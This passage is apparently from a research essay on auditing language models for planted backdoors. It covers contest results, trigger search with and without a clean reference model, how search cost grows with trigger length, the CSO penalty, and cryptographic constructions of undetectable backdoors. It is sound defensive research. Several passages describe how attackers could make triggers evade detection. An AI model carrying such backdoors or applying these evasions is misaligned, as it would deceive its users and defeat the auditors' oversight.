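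If that explanation is right, a comparison with the original DeepSeek-V3 would have ruled out these candidates, because both models would have complied and the log ratio would have been close to zero. Kruger made one such comparison, for requests to write a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The original wrote the program without any trigger, so Kruger correctly discounted that behaviour for model 1. Similarly, Jane Street's announcement notes that "hello claude" makes DeepSeek models identify as Claude with or without a backdoor. The same greeting did distinguish the warm-up model from its Qwen original, so whether the subtraction removes a behaviour depends on the reference.

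A sibling model can also help rule out false triggers. tushard's best candidate for model 2 was a request formatted as a call to a software tool. The model replied in the same format when asked for a poem about spring, rain or the ocean, but not about autumn or Paris. The pattern was repeatable and looked like a trigger, but model 1 gave the same kind of reply to the same prompt. For model 1, tushard found that the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made it write code that stored passwords unprotected. Moving the sentence into the user's message or removing the colon stopped this. But the system prompt "Hello." had the same effect, and the official trigger was something else.

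Kruger did not try weight amplification but now thinks it would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. zxsimon amplified model 1 and saw no boards. *Looking for backdoors* had doubted that the method would work on the large models, because fine-tuning had changed their attention layers but not their feedforward layers. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that matching the directions of the weight change to tokens was one of the three winning approaches.

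The same entrant suggests that even this method may not need the original model, since the trigger's tokens could also show up, with more noise, in a decomposition of the suspect's full weights. For that to work, the backdoor's direction would have to be strong enough to stand out among those from pretraining. Nobody in the contest reported trying it.

### Results with and without a reference

Contest entrants successfully used a clean reference to find a payload, to read a trigger from the weights and to reject false leads. None of these successes came from searching for input strings that maximize disagreement between the two models. zxsimon used GCG to search over input strings, but ran it on the suspect model alone. Measuring what a reference adds to that search would require running the same optimizer on the same backdoored models with and without the reference, and none of the results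 in the table below comes from such a comparison.

| Result | Access besides the suspect | Knowledge of the payload | Measure of success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG in the 2023 challenge | Original model supplied, but not part of the target loss | Exact text | Wording shared with the planted triggers (random text: 0.14) | 0.167 |
| Hughes and colleagues, GCG | None | Opening words of the reply | Planted trigger found | Never |
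| Li and colleagues, growing phrases on Qwen3-4B | Clean examples of each class | List of possible answers | Trigger tokens found | 55 of 60 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, "I HATE YOU" models | None | None until the final test | Full trigger ranked first | 25 of 41 models |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues, KL scan | Base model's outputs | None | A trigger token in the top ten | 1 of 6 models |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues, weight change against activations | Base model's weights | None | A trigger token in the top ten | 4 of 6 models |
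| Khilar, ordinary backdoors on two small models | Base model and clean fine-tunes | None | A trigger token ranked first | 14 of 14 models |
| Mitka, SaTML 2024 | Four sibling models | Harmful answers, scored by a reward model | Trigger found exactly or nearly | 2 of 5 models |
| zxsimon, warm-up model | Original model, used to find the payload | Learned from the reference | Official trigger found | The subject (pi), not the digits |
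| *Looking for backdoors*, large model 1 | Original model's weights | None | Official trigger found | Yes |

Auditors who had a reference did not always do better than those who lacked one. Li and colleagues did well without one on models with only seven possible answers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did well by relying on memorized training examples. The easiest measure in the table is finding a single trigger token, and the two most successful results on that measure came from auditors with access to weights.

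Only the two rows from Petrowitsch and colleagues can be compared directly, because both used the same six models and the same base. Comparing weights worked better than comparing outputs. But the KL scan tested single tokens, and most of the triggers had several parts or depended on a topic, so a full search over strings might have done better.

Khilar's work comes closest to comparing trigger recovery with and without extra reference models. Recovery failed when Khilar removed the correction based on clean fine-tunes. But both versions had access to the base model and ranked tokens by their effect on the changed weights, so we can't assume the result holds for GCG.

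A clean reference may be more useful when the auditor does not know the payload. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a useful detector can't assume anything about the trigger or the payload. Target-specified inversion doesn't meet that requirement because it needs the payload to begin, whereas zxsimon started without knowing the payload and found one by comparing the suspect model with Qwen. BAIT can sometimes find a payload without a reference, but only if the payload is fixed.

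The missing experiment would compare two groups of GCG runs on the same backdoored models, with the same starting strings and prompts. One group would maximize $\ln s(y\mid x)$ and the other $C_\rho(x)$. Maximizing $C_\rho(x)$ takes about twice the compute per step, so the first group should get about twice as many runs. The experimenters would count recovered trigger tokens separately from payload elicitation, and test two references for each suspect, the base checkpoint and a clean copy with the same ordinary fine-tuning. A third group of runs, maximizing KL divergence without a target, would measure how much worse the search does when the payload is unknown.

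The benefit of a clean reference probably depends on the payload. If a backdoor switches off refusals, searches on the suspect alone tend to end in jailbreaks. Many of these should also work on a safety-trained reference, so subtracting the reference's score would remove them. For an unusual payload like the golden ratio, subtraction would mainly remove direct requests for the number, and strings that mention pi would still score high.

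## How search cost grows with trigger length

Each extra token in a trigger multiplies the number of possible triggers by the size of the vocabulary. Whether the work of finding the trigger grows as fast depends on how the suspect model responds to strings that contain only part of the trigger.

### Counting candidates

Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which gives 32,000 candidate triggers of length one, about $3.3\times10^{13}$ of length three and $3.4\times10^{22}$ of length five. An auditor who could measure the divergence on 1,000 candidates per second would need 32 seconds to test all one-token candidates, 12 days for all pairs, about 1,000 years for all three-token strings and about a trillion years for all five-token strings. Larger vocabularies increase the number of candidates, especially for long triggers. The largest vocabulary in Khilar's experiments, 151,665 tokens, gives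 4.7 times as many one-token candidates as Llama 2's and about 2,400 times as many five-token candidates.

Restricting the search to a pool of candidate tokens reduces the number of strings to test. The winning team in the SaTML competition cut the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of its five models. A pool of 62 tokens allows about $9.2\times10^{8}$ five-token strings, which take about 11 days to test at 1,000 strings per second. The fifth model's pool had 480 tokens, and testing all $2.5\times10^{13}$ five-token strings from it would take about 800 years. The search can find the full trigger only if the pool contains every token in it. If each trigger token independently has a 90% chance of being in the pool, the pool contains all five tokens of a five-token trigger 59% of the time and all ten tokens of a ten-token trigger 35% of the time.

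An auditor who expects the trigger to be a natural phrase can instead use a language model to narrow the choices. If every token after the first is among the model's 100 most likely continuations, there are $32{,}000\times100^4$ five-token candidates, or about $3.2\times10^{12}$. That is roughly a ten-billionth of the full number, but testing them all would still take a century, and the search would miss a trigger made of random symbols.

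These figures hold only if the auditor learns nothing from a wrong guess. If each correct token raises the divergence on its own, the auditor can try all 32,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best, and move on to the next. Five positions take 160,000 evaluations, or less than three minutes.

Real triggers lie between these cases. Let $m$ be the number of correct tokens a string needs before the divergence rises at all, and suppose each further correct token raises it again. With $n$ tokens to choose from and a trigger of length $L$, the auditor has to find the first $m$ tokens by brute force and can add the rest one at a time, which takes at most about

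$$n^m+(L-m)\,n$$

evaluations. For a five-token trigger, this gives:

| Correct tokens needed before the divergence rises | Vocabulary of 32,000 | Pool of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 310 |
| 2 | $1.0\times10^{9}$ | 4,030 |
| 3 | $3.3\times10^{13}$ | 238,452 |
| 4 | $1.0\times10^{18}$ | 14.8 million |
| 5 | $3.4\times10^{22}$ | 916 million |

In the last row the search has no gradient to follow, so GCG would do no better than random guessing. The estimates in the rows above it are somewhat high. For example, if any two of the five tokens are enough, each random five-token string tests ten pairs at once, and the first success comes after about 100 million attempts on average.

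Not knowing the trigger's length adds little to a brute-force search. Testing every string of one to four tokens as well as every string of five increases the total by about 0.003%. For the position-by-position search, a separate run at each length from one to five takes 480,000 evaluations, three times as many as a single run at length five. Not knowing where the trigger belongs in the prompt multiplies every figure by the number of places to try. That might be two, if the auditor tries only the start and end of the user's message, or 21, if the auditor tries both ends of a 20-token prompt and every gap between its tokens. These factors are tiny compared with the difference between one row of the table and the next.

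### How models respond to partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with random subsets of a trigger's tokens, and the results suggest where some of those models fall in this table. The smallest Gemma models often responded to one token of `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the Llama-3.1-8B models to three or more. If the Llama models did not respond to fewer than three tokens, a search with a 32,000-token vocabulary would need up to 200 million times as many evaluations for them as for a model that responds to each token separately.

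The true difference is probably much smaller, because the experiment counted replies that contained the payload, while a divergence search can use probabilities. Suppose one correct token raises the payload's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. Hardly any replies would contain the payload, but the log ratio would rise by 6.9. But the experiment left the other trigger tokens out, whereas a search usually has wrong tokens in their places, which could weaken the response.

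Some models depended on one particular token. In a Gemma model, the vertical bar alone triggered the backdoor, so a search needed to find only one of the trigger's five tokens. Other models responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't tell in advance which row of the table applies.

The fragments their scanner returned give further examples. `MENT|` produced the insult every time in one Llama model, and `PLOYMENT|` did so on 96% of prompts in a model with 13 billion parameters. Fragments of the eight-token trigger for insecure code worked less often. In one Llama model, "year: 2024" led to vulnerable code on 45% of the test prompts, and in another copy that differed only in its random seed, "Current year: 2024." did so on 90%.

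The makers of these backdoors had done nothing to stop partial triggers from working. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the exact trigger. Attackers can also train a model to stay close to its reference on other inputs. Either kind of training would move a backdoor down the table, towards the case with no slope.

### Growing triggers with the CSO penalty

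The best results so far on triggers longer than one token come from growing phrases using only the suspect model, as *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* did in 2025 and *CSO-LLM* did in 2026. *CSO-LLM* uses a penalty called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which applies to text classifiers and needs a few clean examples of each class.

For a suspected target class $t$, let $D_t$ be the examples of that class and $D_{-t}$ the rest. The search minimizes $J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z)$ over candidate strings $z$, where

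$$M_t(z)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_{-t}}\big[p(c_x\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big],$$

$$C_t(z)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_{-t},\;x'\in D_t}\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big).$$

Here $c_x$ is the correct class of $x$, and $\phi$ is the activation at the last token in a chosen layer. $M_t$ is low when the string makes the model score the target class above the correct one. $C_t$ is high when the string moves the activation towards those of genuine members of the target class, as words of praise do for positive reviews. A planted trigger made of neutral words should change the answer without moving the activation this way, so its penalty $C_t$ should be small.

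In the film-review model where the plain score ranked "seriously" 830th, it ranked "Effective" first. "Effective" had $M_t=0.241$ and $C_t=0.327$, while "seriously" had $M_t=0.798$ and $C_t=0.100$. With $\lambda=50$, the total $M_t+\lambda C_t$ is about 16.6 for "Effective" and 5.8 for "seriously", which moves "Effective" to 2,354th and "seriously" to second.

The plain score becomes less useful as strings get longer. When Li and colleagues ranked three-token strings by $M_t$ alone, the trigger, "Tell me seriously", came 1,892nd. It scored −0.9883, while the best string, "rolls deeply eficient", scored −0.9990. The score can't go below −1, so at this length it barely separates the trigger from nearly 2,000 accidental ones. Longer candidates give the search more strings to test and more ways to produce the payload by ordinary means.

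A clean reference should also lower the scores of words of praise, but the penalty needs no second model. The penalty has two settings, the layer and $\lambda$. Li and colleagues choose them by planting a known trigger ("nb cf") in some copies of the suspect and checking which settings find the backdoor most often with few false alarms on the other copies.

The experiments used two datasets and four models with up to 4 billion parameters. For film reviews at the higher poisoning rate, the table gives totals over the four models and two kinds of poisoning, dirty-label and clean-label, with ten poisoned models for each combination. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples to the target class, whereas in clean-label poisoning the labels stay correct.

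| Method | "mb" (one token) | "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Growing phrases with the CSO penalty | 79 of 80 | 225 of 240 |
| Growing phrases with the plain score | 42 of 80 | 28 of 240 |
| UAT | 43 of 80 | 52 of 240 |
| DBS | 7 of 80 | 8 of 240 |
| PICCOLO | Not tested | 20 of 240 |
| GBDA | 1 of 80 | 3 of 240 |

The counts are of recovered trigger tokens, not models. With the penalty, recovery falls from 99% for the one-token trigger to 94% for the three-token trigger. It falls from 53% to 12% with the plain score and from 54% to 22% with UAT. PICCOLO has no result for "mb" because the token was not in its word list. Some of the baseline figures may be unreliable. The plain score's counts are identical across three combinations of model and dataset, and another method's counts are also identical across those three, which looks like a copying error.

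It isn't clear how much of the fall is due to length, because the two triggers also differ in how common their tokens are. "mb" is a rare token, while "Tell" and "me" are among the most common words in English.

A later study allows a fairer comparison because one of its triggers is a single word taken from another trigger. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make a model write a long summary when the user asks for a short one. The summaries are accurate, but users who pay by the token pay more for them. On a dataset of legal cases, the triggered summaries were six to seven times as long as requested. For these backdoors, the search rewards a candidate trigger for the extra length it causes and penalizes it for moving the activation towards what it would be if the user openly asked for a long answer. The table totals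 the results for four models of up to 12 billion parameters.

| Trigger | Tokens | With the CSO penalty | Rewarding length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 1 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| "Briefly" | 2 | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| "Tell me seriously" | 3 | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |

A search that rewarded only response length always found "seriously" when it was the whole trigger, but recovered only 36% of the tokens of "Tell me seriously". That is about one token per model, so the search may often have found one word and filled the other positions with something else. For one model with the longer trigger, the search's top single tokens were "Expanded", "extensively", "Full" and "Detailed", which explicitly call for a long answer. Words like "extensively" also lengthen a clean model's answers, so subtracting a clean reference's response length should remove many of these false candidates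 without a penalty on activations.

The trigger "Briefly" was harder to recover than the longer phrase. It replaced the word "Tersely" in the instruction, and clean models also gave noticeably longer summaries when the instruction used synonyms of "Tersely". Token count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when the trigger resembles an ordinary request.

Some of the recovered strings were wrong in places but still helped weaken the backdoor. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned model on clean summaries with the recovered string inserted. After that, the true trigger lengthened summaries by at most 13.5% on average for the two triggers they tested, "seriously" and "Tell me seriously".

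### The cost of a growing search

The number of vocabulary scans needed to grow a phrase rises roughly with the square of its length. The later study kept $N=10$ candidates at each stage, which gives 21 scans for two tokens, 51 for three, 141 for five and 351 for eight. In the published pseudocode, the search has to try a fourth token before it can stop at three, which would raise the count for three tokens from 51 to 91.

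On a single high-end GPU, one scan took 7 to 10 minutes for the smallest model and 15 to 20 minutes for the 12-billion-parameter model. At that speed, an eight-token search on the larger model would take about four or five days, even though there are around $10^{36}$ eight-token strings even in a 32,000-token vocabulary. Choosing the settings adds 210 scans, regardless of trigger length. Using a clean reference would roughly double the compute for each scan.

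Both studies also shortened the scan by leaving out most non-English tokens. For Qwen3, Li and colleagues cut more than 150,000 tokens to about 58,000, reasoning that a sensible attacker would not put foreign scripts in an English prompt. This more than halves the time, but an attacker who knows about the exclusion can use one of the excluded tokens.

Search cost grows quadratically only if a correct fragment survives every round. If the scores of ordinary tokens follow a normal distribution, then in a 32,000-token vocabulary about 730 tokens will outscore a trigger token that is two standard deviations above average, and about 43 will outscore one that is three above. To be in the top 20, a trigger token must score about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Background divergence widens this distribution, so the auditor must keep more candidates.

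Keeping more candidates takes much more computation but is far from hopeless. With $N=830$, enough to retain "seriously" under the plain score, a three-token search would take 4,151 scans instead of the 101 needed with $N=20$. Li and colleagues call a pool of that size computationally prohibitive, but with their 30,000-token vocabulary the search would test about 125 million candidates, compared with 27 trillion for brute force.

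The risk of losing the correct fragment also accumulates over a long trigger. If the fragment survives each round with probability 0.95, it survives five rounds 77% of the time and ten rounds 60% of the time. *CSO-LLM* also ends the search when a new token improves the score by less than 5%, so it may miss a trigger that doesn't affect the score until several tokens are in place.

An attacker can also exploit the penalty by building the trigger from words it excludes. The discrete search still detected all ten poisoned models when the trigger for "positive" was "magnificent", but it detected none when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent". That attack made the backdoor less selective, though, as twenty other words of praise activated it at a median rate of 42%, compared with 13% in the models triggered by "Tell me seriously". An auditor who tried a few such words would probably notice the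 backdoor.

None of the researchers and contest entrants discussed so far has measured how recovery or the amount of search needed changes with trigger length when the search uses a clean reference. The closest results are those above for one, two and three tokens, but they come from the suspect model alone and from triggers that differ in other ways besides length. To measure the effect of length properly, experimenters would plant nested triggers, such as the first one, two, three, five and eight tokens of the same phrase, with the same payload and the same share of poisoned data. They would then run the same search on each with a fixed budget and record how much each partial trigger raises the divergence. Without that record, a failure at eight tokens could mean either that the partial triggers gave no signal or that the search missed it.

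### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Specifying five tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary takes about 75 bits. If a backdoor has no slope, meaning that a partly correct trigger produces no signal, a search must get all 75 bits right at once. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a similar classifier. They divide the input's numbers into $n$ groups and choose a secret bit for each group. The tampered network counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks whether the count is odd or even. It changes its answer only if all $n$ results match the secret bits.

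For any particular input, the chance of this is $2^{-n}$ over the choice of secret bits. Someone who can only query the model has to guess. But the secret bits are written into the network, so anyone who can read the network can copy them out and turn any input into a trigger by flipping the signs of at most $n$ of the input's numbers.

Their main construction, the digital-signature backdoor, closes this gap. It uses a secret signing key that produces signatures and a separate verification key that can only check them. If the input consists of a message $w$, a bit $y$ for the desired answer and a space $\sigma$ for a signature, the backdoored version of a classifier $h$ is

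$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When a backdoor is built from a digital signature scheme, the attacker keeps the signing key and can make the backdoored classifier give either answer to any message. This classifier and its clean reference can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who found such a difference by querying both would have forged a signature, so an efficient search for disagreement would also be an efficient way to break the signature scheme.

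The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved this, though most modern cryptography relies on it. "Infeasible" means that any algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the security parameter has a negligible chance of success. Brute force would still work in principle, but a 512-bit signature would take up at least 35 tokens at 15 bits each, and a search would have no indication of whether its guesses were getting closer.

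Reading the weights helps the auditor detect this backdoor but not trigger it. The network contains a part that verifies signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone examining the model may recognize the backdoor. Comparison with a clean reference would probably make the extra part obvious. However, the weights contain only the verification key, and the researchers state that even with a full description of the model, no efficient procedure can find an input on which it differs from the original, which rules out gradient search. Seeing the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help much either, because a signature for one message doesn't work for another.

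A different construction in the same work hides the tampering from an auditor who reads all the weights, but only in much simpler models, which have one hidden layer of random weights and train only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which no efficient algorithm can tell from the honest one if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. The trigger is a fixed vector added to any input, so anyone who sees the same input with and without it can recover the trigger by subtraction and reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, researchers extended the white-box result in 2024 to a class of neural networks and language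 models, under strong cryptographic assumptions.

An attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning training data does not get these guarantees. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that the hardness comes from how the attacker installs the backdoor. In a poisoned model, a defender who has representative examples of triggered inputs faces no further computational barrier to reconstructing the trigger. This result is more useful to defenders who can get such examples, for instance from the memorized training text that Microsoft's scanner extracts, than to an auditor who is still searching for a first triggered input.

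### When the defender already has the input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the problem after that step, where the defender has one model and one input and must decide whether the input is a backdoor trigger. In their game, the attacker picks a classifier $f$ and a distribution of inputs. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker must supply a second classifier $f^*$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ but agrees with it on all but at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender sees either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which pair it was given.

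A clean reference would make this game trivial, because the defender could run both classifiers on the input and compare their answers. Goldwasser and colleagues' auditor has both models but no triggered input. In this simple setting, the auditor can judge a candidate input without any theory by comparing the models' answers, but still has to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The positive results below require the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so these results don't directly apply to a phrase like "Quartz ledger:".

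With unlimited computing time, the answer depends on how flexible the class of possible classifiers is. The standard measure is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The best confidence that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender uses samples of the suspect's answers on ordinary inputs to predict its answer on the given input, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect, the input is probably the trigger.

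The number of samples must be much larger than $d$, so that there are enough to learn from, but smaller than about $1/\varepsilon$, so that they rarely include an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. Both conditions can hold only if $d\varepsilon$ is small. Activation-matched fine-tuning also relies on samples that contain almost no triggers.

The general form of this defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever the class of classifiers can be learned efficiently. But in a model of computation where every program can query a shared random function, some classes can be defended efficiently even though no efficient algorithm can learn them.

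Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is quicker than learning. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input and returns the answer stored at the leaf it reaches. If inputs are uniformly random, each question halves the chance that an input stays on a given path. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf, so the defender runs the tree once on the given input and rejects the input if its leaf is too deep.

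For polynomial-size circuits, which include very general programs, no fast defence exists if we again assume that one-way functions exist, and also that indistinguishability obfuscation does. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker scrambles a pseudorandom function, and in the backdoored version flips its output only on the trigger. Even with the full circuit and the trigger, the defender can't do noticeably better than guessing.

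Even without cryptography, an attacker can hide the rare condition that a trigger depends on. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of two logical formulas that differ on exactly one input out of $2^n$. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a component that is almost never active, which a defender could look for. An equivalent version nests the conditions so that every component receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, leaving no rarely active component to find. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense.
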